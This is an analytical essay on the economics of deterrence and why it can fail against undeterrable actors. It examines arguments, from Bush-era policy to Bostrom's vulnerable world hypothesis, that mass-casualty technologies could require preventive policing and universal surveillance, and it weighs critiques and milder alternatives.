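# Deterrence and undeterrable actors: whether the threat of mass killing by individuals requires preventive policing

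## How threats of punishment prevent harm, and three ways they fail

Deterrence means preventing an act by giving the person who might commit it reason to expect a bad result. Criminal law depends on it, since courts punish robbers partly so that other people will decide against robbery. Governments also use it on one another, as in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Lawyers and economists call a response that comes after the harm *ex post* and one that comes before it *ex ante*. Punishment is an ex post response, but it is useful because the prospect of it prevents attacks ex ante.

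Threats of punishment can fail against people who do not fear the punishment, will not live to suffer it, or expect that nobody will ever trace the act to them. An *undeterrable actor* is someone whom no available threat of punishment would stop from a given act. Societies have always been able to live with a few such people because one person could usually kill only a limited number of others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what happens if that limit disappears. He uses the name "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act to destroy civilization even at the risk of great harm to themselves. If one of them could kill on a mass scale, punishing the culprit afterwards would come too late to protect anyone. This is the argument for *preventive policing*, which means monitoring and intervening to stop an act before it happens, whether or not the person could be deterred. The strength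 of that argument depends a good deal on how threats work.

### The offender's calculation

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else and face different benefits and costs. For a risk-neutral person, meaning someone who judges a gamble only by its average outcome, the rule becomes very simple. The law professor Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, puts it this way: the person acts if and only if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction. In symbols, the person offends when

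b > p × s

where b is the benefit of the offence to the offender, p is the probability that punishment follows, and s is the severity of the punishment, measured in the same units as b.

Suppose a warehouse worker could steal equipment worth $2,000 to them. One theft in four ends in conviction, and the worker would pay $12,000 to avoid everything that conviction brings (the fine, the lost job, the shame). The expected punishment is 0.25 × $12,000, or $3,000, so the worker leaves the equipment alone. Now the cameras break and the chance of conviction drops to one in ten. The expected punishment falls to $1,200, which is less than the equipment is worth, so the worker steals it. The employer could fix the cameras, or lawmakers could raise the penalty until the worker would pay more than $20,000 to avoid it, which would deter the theft even with the cameras broken.

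Becker emphasized that trade-off between p and s. Catching and convicting people takes police, judges and juries, so a government can save money by convicting fewer offenders and punishing each one more severely. He thought this was a promising explanation for why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with low rates of capture. He also asked "how many offenses should be permitted", since beyond some point preventing one more costs more than it saves. This approach is reasonable for theft, but it looks much less reasonable for an offence that could kill a large part of a city's population, where even one failure of deterrence may be too many.

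Becker denied that the model requires offenders to have perfect knowledge or calculate at lightning speed. It also places no restriction on what they want. The benefit b can be money, revenge, or the deaths of strangers. Someone who wants many people dead, chooses effective means and gives up when the expected punishment becomes too great is rational in the only sense the model uses, however monstrous the aim. A threat can deter that person, yet may fail to deter a loving parent who steals medicine for a dying child. Whether someone can be deterred therefore depends on the person, the act and the threat together, and it tells us little about whether the person is mad or wicked. *The Future of Deterrence* (Schwarz 2005), a study of security policy, similarly treats deterrence as existing only in the relationship between the party making a threat and the party hearing it.

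### Three failures

Changing one term at a time in the warehouse example shows how punishment loses its grip.

| Case | b | p | s | p × s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offender | $2,000 | 0.25 | $12,000 | $3,000 | Refrains |
| Indifferent to the penalty | $2,000 | 0.25 | $0 | $0 | Offends |
| Dies in the act | $2,000 | 0 | $12,000 | $0 | Offends |
| Unlikely to be identified | $2,000 | 0.01 | $12,000 | $120 | Offends |

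The value of s is zero for a person who doesn't care about losing anything. Excellent police and quick courts won't deter this person, because the state can't take away anything they would miss. Few people are indifferent to everything, but deterrence also fails when the penalty doesn't affect the things a person does care about.

An attacker who dies in the act may have dreaded prison as much as anyone else, and investigators may name the culprit within the hour, but the probability of punishing that person is zero. Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, a study of American strategy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, notes that people who plan to kill themselves in an attack have no reason to care about punishment afterwards. This applies only to penalties that fall on the attacker in person. Threats against a cause, family or organisation that outlives the attacker raise separate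 questions.

In the remaining case, the attacker is alive and afraid of punishment, but nobody can identify them. Security specialists call identifying the attacker *attribution*. Knopf quotes strategists as saying that groups that are hard to strike back at "lack a return address".

Some of these failures are easier for a government to repair than others. A government can in theory offset a low p by raising s. If the chance of conviction is one in a hundred, a penalty that the thief considers as bad as losing more than $200,000 would be enough. Raising one term does not help if the other is zero. Raising s also has a limit, because a government cannot take more from a person than that person has to lose.

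A threat's effect depends on what the offender believes p and s to be. Schwarz gives three conditions for a threat to work in an acute conflict: the threatening side must communicate it clearly, the other side must conclude that the punishment would outweigh the gain from the planned act, and the threat must be credible. A fair probability that the punishment will follow is enough for credibility. A government can undermine deterrence by failing to publicise its threat, by threatening something that nobody believes it would do, or by making punishment look inevitable. People who expect to suffer s whatever they do gain nothing by refraining. Knopf makes a related argument that the Bush administration's talk of pre-emption and regime change undercut its efforts to deter attacks.

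### Denial and incapacitation

Everything so far concerns *deterrence by punishment*, which discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Schwarz credits the distinction to Glenn Snyder, an early theorist of deterrence. He sees an advantage in denial because defence limits what opponents can do, whereas punishment hurts them but leaves them to decide how to respond.

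Becker's condition can be extended to this case with two more terms. Let q be the chance that the act succeeds and c the dollar value of the money, effort and time the attempt takes. A person who benefits only from success acts when q × b > p × s + c. If punishment means nothing to the person, s is zero, but with b at $2,000 and c at $300, the person still gives up once q drops below 0.15. Denial, which lowers the chance of success, can therefore deter someone whom punishment cannot, provided that the person minds wasting the effort. Fanatics are harder to deter this way. If success is worth $1 million to the attacker and c is still $300, q has to fall below 0.0003 before the attempt stops looking worthwhile.

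*Incapacitation* does not depend on how the person weighs the threat of punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, defines it as the crimes averted by physically isolating convicted offenders in prison. Police who arrest a plotter incapacitate that plotter whether or not the arrest frightens anyone else. Incapacitation thus avoids all three failures in the table, but the authorities must know whom to lock up. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for American policymakers, reports that roughly 2 to 5 per cent of offenders commit half or more of all crimes, and that researchers have tried and failed to identify them in advance.

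### Certainty matters more than severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the probability of punishment deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling its severity. But Nagin concludes that, for real offenders, the certainty of being caught is a much more effective deterrent than the severity of the punishment.

Nagin bases his point about severity on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Two of them looked at young people reaching the age at which they face adult courts and much harsher penalties. Lee and McCrary, using criminal records from Florida, found no meaningful drop in offending at 18. Hjalmarsson found that young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing change in their behaviour. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond,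 Virginia. California's "three strikes" law had a larger effect. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group with one, but the threatened sentence was 25 years or more, and the cost of imposing it probably far exceeded the benefit. The strongest response came in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, where the imminent prospect of even a short jail term made people pay. Nagin infers that the first increments of punishment deter, but that lengthening an already long sentence has little further effect, possibly none.

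The evidence on the certainty of punishment comes largely from changes in policing. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In a later randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the highest-crime locations cut crime calls there by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to try, and he finds limited evidence that better detective work deters crime.

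*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of how people's estimates of risk shape their conduct, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Researchers explain this ranking differently. Becker inferred that offenders must like risk, because a risk-averse person would fear a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000 more than a 40 per cent chance of losing $500. Nagin points to the informal consequences of arrest, such as censure by friends and family and loss of standing, which begin at the police station and hardly depend on the sentence. The formula also suggests that longer sentences have little effect where p is small, because each extra unit of severity adds only p to the expected punishment.

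These studies cover thieves, robbers and people with unpaid fines, most of whom want to get away with it and go home. We can't assume that the numbers apply to a person intent on mass killing. But I think the logic still suggests that harsher punishment would add little deterrence.

Legal systems already reserve their heaviest penalties for killing on any scale. The certainty of arrest still matters, but for an attacker who is indifferent to prison, it matters before the attack rather than afterwards, because arrest on the way would prevent the one thing that attacker wants.

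### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Economists have studied the same problem in accident law. A society can control a dangerous activity through *liability*, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterward, or through *regulation*, which sets safety rules in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

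In civil liability, inability to pay limits the size of the sanction (s), and escape from suit lowers its probability (p). In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as they would one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they own. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and might spend too little on its safety. Shavell concludes that liability alone gives such parties too little reason to reduce risk.

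The parallel with mass killing is close but imperfect. A careless laboratory that could start an epidemic is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, because the possible harm far exceeds what its owners could pay. But a threat can deter a deliberate killer without matching the harm, as long as it outweighs the killer's benefit. Someone who would gain a modest inheritance from a poisoning may refrain for fear of prison, however many bystanders the poison would also kill. The threat can fall short when the benefit grows with the number of deaths, as it does for someone who wants the deaths themselves, because the penalty cannot exceed the loss of one person's liberty or life.

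Intervening earlier can narrow the gap. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act that benefits the person who commits it by 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only once harm occurs, the threat deters only people with assets of at least 500, since a tenth of 500 is 50. If the law always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Criminal law does something similar when it punishes attempts that hurt nobody.

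A penalty for the act still depends on people fearing it and on the state finding the offender. Where sanctions are too weak for either reason, Shavell favours preventing the act outright, such as by fencing a reservoir when polluters are hard to catch. But putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving would be far too expensive. And where the state cannot tell which people carrying guns will threaten someone, it may do better to punish those who brandish them than to ban carrying. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge about risk and liability deters less when injurers cannot pay or are not sued.

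The fence keeps everyone out, so it works without anyone knowing who the polluters are. But preventive policing of individuals requires officers to decide whom to watch and whom to stop before anyone has done harm. According to Shavell's analysis, a state that knows little about the danger should prefer to wait in that situation.

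## The argument that undeterrable people make preventive policing necessary

Shavell advises a state that knows little about a danger to wait, which makes sense if society can absorb the harm that happens in the meantime. The argument for preventive policing starts from harm too great for society to absorb. American officials made a version of this argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Bostrom later developed it in much more detail.

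### After 11 September

In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy* (2002), President George W. Bush said that the September 11 attacks had taken a few dozen men and a few hundred thousand dollars. He argued that enemies had once needed great armies and industries to endanger the United States, but that even weak states and small groups might soon be able to do so. He said that deterrence, by which he meant threatening whole countries with overwhelming retaliation, "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks" that have no country or people to protect. Bush allowed that Cold War strategies still applied in some cases, but he wanted the country to be ready for pre-emptive action.

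The administration turned the speech into policy that September, in its National Security Strategy. The chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, quotes the West Point address. According to the Arms Control Association, the strategy says that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work" against terrorists who set out to kill innocent people, and that the United States must adapt its idea of an imminent threat. PBS (2002) quotes the strategy's further argument that a greater threat makes doing nothing riskier, so the country might have to act first without knowing when or where the enemy would strike.

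The argument relies on expected harm. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a group will kill 100 people, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths. If the group could kill a million people, the expected toll at the same odds is 1,000 deaths. As the possible toll rises, a government needs less evidence to justify intervening, unless it also counts the harm that intervening does.

Bush was talking about dictators as well as terrorists, but whether states such as Iraq were beyond deterrence is a separate dispute. He argued that terrorist networks were beyond deterrence because they have no country to strike. That rules out retaliation against a nation, but the members of a network may still fear capture, failure, or the loss of something else they care about.

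In *Liberty and Armageddon*, the human rights scholar Michael Ignatieff asked what would happen if terrorists obtained weapons of mass destruction, and distinguished three kinds of terrorism by what the terrorists have to lose. Members of self-determination movements may not value their own lives, but they can fear what would happen to the population they claim to represent. Ignatieff thought Palestinian suicide bombers unlikely to use such weapons, because the weapons would kill many Palestinians and Israeli retaliation would kill more. Global terrorists such as al-Qaeda have no such population, and the prospect that Afghans would suffer for the September 11 attacks did not restrain the men who had trained in Afghanistan. Loners, the third kind, also have no constituency.

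Ignatieff did not consider every loner undeterrable. On his reading, the men who shot Presidents Kennedy and Reagan wanted notoriety and wanted to survive to enjoy it. He thought the chief menace was the nihilist who cares nothing for fame and wishes to destroy everyone, including himself. Ignatieff inferred these motives from a handful of cases and cited random shootings as a sign that there was no shortage of such people. This is weak evidence that no threat would have stopped them. But the argument holds even if there are few of them, because police might prevent ninety-nine attacks and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction would "need succeed only once".

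In *Strategic Terrorism* (2013), Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that the problem might grow because the cost of mass killing was falling steeply, mainly due to biotechnology. For most of history, deadlier weapons took more money and industry to make. The project that built the first atomic bombs employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost more than $26 billion in 2013 money. Only a few states could afford such weapons, and their leaders had whole countries to lose. Myhrvold believed that nearly anybody with modest resources would become able to kill on a mass scale.

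Myhrvold argued for prevention by ruling out the alternatives. Retaliation fails, he argued, because nobody knows where to find stateless groups, and because some of them hope to provoke reprisals. If Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had attacked a foreign country instead, Americans would have thought it absurd for that country to attack his home town. Guarding targets fails too, since terrorists who have reached an airport or a harbour with a weapon of mass destruction have all but won. He concluded that the remaining option is to go after them before they have built the weapon.

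Myhrvold also questioned the maxim of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He estimated how many deaths civil liberties allow by multiplying the number of criminals, the harm each does and the share of that harm police could prevent without those liberties. About 14,600 people were murdered in the United States in 2011, and he guessed that repealing the Bill of Rights might have prevented a few per cent of those deaths at most. At 3 per cent, that is about 440 lives a year, a small loss for keeping those liberties compared with the roughly 30,000 people who died on the roads. But a single attack that killed 100,000 people, his suggested threshold for "strategic" terrorism, would equal more than two centuries of those losses. The calculation leaves out the harm that unrestrained police would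 do, although Myhrvold acknowledged that governments had abused such powers, as when the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

In Becker's terms, most of Myhrvold's case concerns p, the probability of punishment. He conceded that capturing or killing al-Qaeda's entire leadership soon after September 2001 might have deterred others. If so, those others were deterrable but hard to catch, and better intelligence could restore the threat of punishment. Ignatieff's nihilist is a harder case because s, the severity of punishment, is zero for him, so catching more people afterwards would not change his decision. Bostrom's argument depends on people of this kind.

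### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

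The semi-anarchic default condition is a description of the present world, and it has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems among states.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

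Under these conditions, some technologies could be disastrous because they would give powerful states an incentive to strike first, and others because they would give millions of people an incentive to each do a little damage. Preventive policing matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that undeterrable people alone make devastation extremely likely.

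Bostrom illustrates the argument with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but nuclear bombs turned out to need material that is very difficult to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have made a bomb from common objects. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government can close physics departments, but the people it shuts out will wonder why, and some will work out the answer. After several cities are destroyed, the authorities seize the ingredients, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

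In this scenario, hundreds of people each destroy a city without needing to coordinate, and together they destroy civilisation. The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be for the world to count as vulnerable. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but if the same effort could kill billions, a single success would be enough to destroy civilisation.

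The argument for preventive policing then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some future technology may allow a great many people to kill on a mass scale, with ingredients too common to control.
2. Among that many people, a few would use it however certain and severe the punishment.
3. Civilisation could not survive the attacks of those few.
4. Every measure short of stopping people while they prepare would let too many attacks through.
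5. If such a technology arrives, states will therefore need to be able to detect and stop nearly everyone who starts preparing an attack.

Bostrom treats the first premise as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that no black ball exists. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) supports this caution by imagining a planet where fire is almost unknown because the air smothers ordinary flames, but where the metallic sands would burn out of control if someone learned enough chemistry to light them. The inhabitants would have every reason to feel safe until shortly before the catastrophe. Nielsen, a physicist, has made only a few rough checks on the chemistry, but the example shows why a good safety record offers limited reassurance, though not how likely such a surprise is on Earth.

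### Why a very small residual could be enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. This is a guess, based on the idea that human character varies so much that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. The motives Bostrom lists include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion and the wish to see what would happen. Not all of these make a person undeterrable. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and someone who is merely curious might well lose interest if arrest were certain.

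To see what the guess implies, suppose that one person in 1,000 would be tempted to commit a massacre if nothing stood in the way, and that the threat of punishment stops 99.9 per cent of them. The threat would be remarkably effective, but one person in a million would still go ahead.

Call this remaining fraction q, and let N be the number of people who are capable of the attack. If they decide independently, each refrains with probability 1 − q, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

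1 − (1 − q)^N

| Capable people (N) | Expected attackers, q = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one attack | The same chance if q is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Without deterrence, q would be one in 1,000, and 1,000 capable people would bring the chance of an attack to 63 per cent. A threat that stops 999 out of every 1,000 tempted people therefore offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of people who could attack, but no more. The risk also accumulates over time. If q is the chance that a person attacks in any one year, then with the threat in place, 10,000 capable people produce a 1 per cent risk each year and a risk of about 39 per cent over fifty years.

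These percentages are not forecasts, partly because the people who could carry out such an attack are not a random sample of humanity. Years of training might screen out the most unstable, or a violent movement might send its members to be trained. People also imitate one another, and Bostrom expects the idea of such attacks to become more prominent after the first one. Some attempts would fail. If one in ten succeeded, the expected number of successful attacks would be a tenth of the number of attackers.

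Still, the calculation shows why deterrence suits harms that a society can tolerate at a low rate. If one person in a million is undeterrable, a country of 300 million has 300 such people. If each kills one victim, the toll is 300, a small fraction of US murders in 2011, and most people would think the law was working well. If each kills 100,000, the toll is 30 million, even though the threat of punishment has stopped the same share of people.

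Bostrom grants that deterring potential attackers makes sense, but holds that for sufficiently destructive technologies deterrence is inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught", because the people he calls the "apocalyptic residual", like Ignatieff's nihilist, would attack anyway.

### Why milder measures might not be enough

The claim that everything else would fail needs the most defending, because governments have many ways to prevent an attack without monitoring everyone. Bostrom thinks restricting materials and equipment is very effective against some threats. It works when an attacker needs something scarce, as the builder of a real nuclear weapon does. It fails when the ingredients are already widely sold by the time someone discovers how to make a weapon from them. Secrecy can delay the spread of a dangerous discovery, but other scientists may rediscover what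 one group suppresses.

Governments could also try to shrink the residual by changing what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving it might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate is this low because of uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that each attacker could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation means the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, so it could take anywhere from one to about 1,200 attackers.

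Halving the residual prevents a disaster only if the number of people needed for one falls between the new size and the old. On a logarithmic scale where each tenfold increase is one step, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a step. If the numbers that would currently lead to disaster are spread evenly over three steps, halving the residual removes 0.3 out of 3, or 10 per cent of the risk. If they are spread evenly over six steps, it removes 5 per cent.

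The results in the table are more hopeful. With a million capable people, halving q cuts the chance of an attack from 63 to 39 per cent, and with 10,000 it cuts the chance almost exactly in half. This is compatible with Bostrom's estimate, which covers cases in which the technology has spread so widely that thousands of people would use it. Reducing the residual does much more good while few people have the capability. Bostrom makes a similar point about the years just after a dangerous discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could exploit it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then make a real difference and give governments time to prepare more lasting protections.

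### What preventive policing would involve

Bostrom argues that if a Type-1 vulnerability emerged, states would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether they could do this depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and how easily police can distinguish them from innocent activity.

Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings for AI to interpret in real time. When the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the feed and may question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide identities until an investigation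 needs them, and software and supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

In Bostrom's illustrative estimate, the price of the system might fall to around $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output for the whole population. He suggests that it could even save money, since it might nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

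Preventive policing would have to cover the whole world. If one person could start a catastrophe that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with a global authority strong enough to make reluctant states comply. Such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carry a risk of its own.

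A government without universal monitoring might resort to locking people up on suspicion, perhaps whenever unreliable indicators put the chance that someone would try to destroy a city above 1 per cent. About 99 in 100 people just over that threshold would be harmless. Bostrom expects that in the easy-nukes scenario, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 of them, and that policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people, assuming the police could be even that accurate.

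In the passage, Bostrom predicts how frightened people would behave in a world where several cities have already been destroyed. He does not recommend the policy for the present, and his notes mention milder versions, such as barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment, or requiring only people on a list of heightened concern to wear the tags.

The whole paper is similarly conditional. Bostrom claims that the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable gives one reason to favour surveillance and global government, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not try to prove the hypothesis, says almost nothing about the potential downsides of surveillance and global government beyond naming them, and does not judge whether they would be desirable on balance. For the near term, he suggests modest first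 steps such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, protection for whistleblowers and stricter rules on whom biotechnology suppliers may sell to.

### Does inadequate deterrence require universal surveillance?

The failure of deterrence does not by itself justify monitoring everybody. Bostrom's further argument rests largely on the idea of a general ability to protect civilisation against whatever technology is invented. Each milder measure fails in some imaginable scenario, and extremely effective policing would work in more scenarios than any of them. But a society only has to deal with the technologies that people actually invent, and several partial measures together may be enough for those.

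In the table, a million capable people give a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack. Suppose that controls on equipment reduce the number of capable people to 10,000, that screening and better mental health care halve q, and that defences make four out of five attempts fail. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 1 to 0.001, and the chance of at least one falls to about 0.1 per cent. None of these measures comes close to solving the problem by itself. Bostrom would reply that in the easy-nukes world nobody can get the number of capable people down to 10,000, and he would be right about that world. The disagreement is then about whether real technologies will be so easy to use, and their ingredients so common, that no control on access could work.

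Surveillance would also have to be nearly perfect. If the world contained 8,000 people who would each destroy a city, a system that intercepted 99.9 per cent of them would still let eight through. To bring the chance of a single success below 1 per cent, it could miss only about one attacker in 800,000. Bostrom does call for extremely high reliability, and constant surveillance would discourage some people who dislike wasted effort, so the system would not have to catch all 8,000. But if one failure is intolerable, as in the worst of these scenarios, the fact that deterrence sometimes fails does not show that surveillance would succeed.

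Surveillance might also create new attackers. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes about global risks, points out that membership of the residual can change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Creeping surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression makes more people want destruction and their attacks seem to justify more repression. If monitoring stopped 90 per cent of attackers but made the residual ten times larger, society would be no safer.

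We cannot learn from a novel how large this effect is, and Ćirković offers no measurements. He presents the idea as a reason for research into deradicalisation, which he thinks could at least gain time. He also accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

Ćirković would begin earlier, by mapping possible technologies so that societies can see where the dangerous ones lie and steer away from them. Comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn makes it look random, but inventions depend on one another in ways that researchers can partly work out. His proposal builds on Bostrom's, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Ćirković answers the worry that such a map would be too complex by pointing out that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. That is encouraging but hardly shows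 that this project would work. A detailed map of the most dangerous technologies would also help people who want to use them to do harm, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

Nielsen calls universal surveillance an extreme solution, best considered if the vulnerable world hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He suspects there are other solutions but does not name them. He also contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear, and sees a range of positions between the two. A technology's danger depends partly on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Defences can therefore move a society towards the friendly end of the range without anyone having to identify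 arsonists.

Even so, Nielsen thinks people dismiss surveillance too quickly. He asks whether it is possible to build "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it will suppress catastrophic threats and protect privacy and other liberties at least as well as today's institutions do. Most surveillance agencies have developed with little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely share their work with bodies that have different motives. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have not yet tried many obvious safeguards. But he offers no design, and a guarantee would have to hold against the government that runs the system.

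Ignatieff started from the case of a nihilist whom nobody could deter, and he concluded that the response should be to strengthen open government. *Liberty and Armageddon* gives a practical reason for this as well as a moral one. Police depend on ordinary people to notice and report things, and people will not help authorities they don't believe in. He feared that secret agencies serving a misinformed public would acquire powers that made nobody safer. He accepted preventive detention where a war on terror made it necessary, but he wanted courts, legislatures and the press to challenge the government's reasons in public.

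## The view that most terrorist groups can be deterred

Ignatieff's nihilist cannot be deterred because he wants nothing that a government could take from him. After 2001, American officials often talked as if terrorists in general were like that. Bush told the cadets at West Point in 2006 that the terrorists "cannot be deterred". In *Global Counterterrorism*, the political scientist Alex Wilner (2008) collected similar remarks by scholars. The scholars cited attackers who welcome death and groups with no territory, and assumed that religious fanatics do not weigh costs against benefits.

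Some political scientists, including Wilner, accept that this describes certain attackers but deny that it describes most terrorist groups. Trager and Zagorcheva make another influential case for this view in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005). Like Becker, they think deterrence does not depend on perfect rationality, and they argue that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose means that serve them, even if some of their members do not.

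### Why organisations choose suicide attacks

Suicide bombing looks like the clearest evidence against this view, but Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, concluded that organisations use it to force concessions from liberal democracies. He tried to collect every suicide attack in the world from 1980 to 2001, and the published paper lists 188. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, whose ideology was Marxist-Leninist, carried out the most, so religious fanaticism could not be the whole explanation.

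Pape thought that many terrorists were "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else", but Trager and Zagorcheva used his evidence to argue the opposite. Although the bomber accepts death, the organisation behind the attack has worldly aims. If attacks stop winning concessions, or make those aims harder to achieve, the organisation has a reason to stop sending bombers.

*Design, inference, and the strategic logic of suicide terrorism* criticises Pape's method because his data contain only cases in which groups used suicide attacks. Even if 90 per cent of these groups were fighting an occupation, this would not be evidence that occupation causes suicide attacks if the same were true of 90 per cent of all terrorist groups. *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture*, a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that occupation is unrelated to suicide bombing. It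 attributes the tactic to organisational factors, such as how young and flexible a group is, and to religious networks through which the tactic spreads. Crenshaw, in *Explaining Suicide Terrorism*, adds that the hundreds of suicide attacks in Iraq after 2003 challenge some of the general explanations.

These criticisms weaken Pape's account of why groups choose suicide attacks, but not the idea that groups make the choice. Abrahms (2006) disputes Pape's claim that terrorism is effective, and this criticism matters more for deterrence. If terrorism seldom wins concessions, groups that persist with it may be misjudging their chances, and a government would have to change their beliefs to deter them. Or they may want something else, such as revenge or recruits, in which case refusing concessions would not discourage them.

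### The people an attack needs

A large attack also requires many people who do not intend to die. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in the RAND study *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, describe terrorism as the work of a system that includes leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians, foot soldiers, religious figures and supporters in the wider population. They consider deterrence alone too limiting and recommend a broader strategy of putting at risk whatever terrorists value. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, grants that a foot soldier willing to blow himself up is probably undeterrable. But a financier may be less committed, and has assets that a government can seize.

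Deterrence also depends on timing. Trager and Zagorcheva treat an attack as a long process, and note that the preparations for 11 September took about five years. Suppose a successful attack would be worth $1 million to a financier, and he faces an expected punishment of $100,000 for helping to fund it. If the plot has a 5 per cent chance of success when the plotters first approach him, his help is worth only $50,000 to him, and he refuses. If they come back when the chance is 50 per cent, his help is worth $500,000 to him, and the same threat no longer deters him. A smaller threatened punishment can therefore deter people at the early stages, although those are often the hardest to detect.

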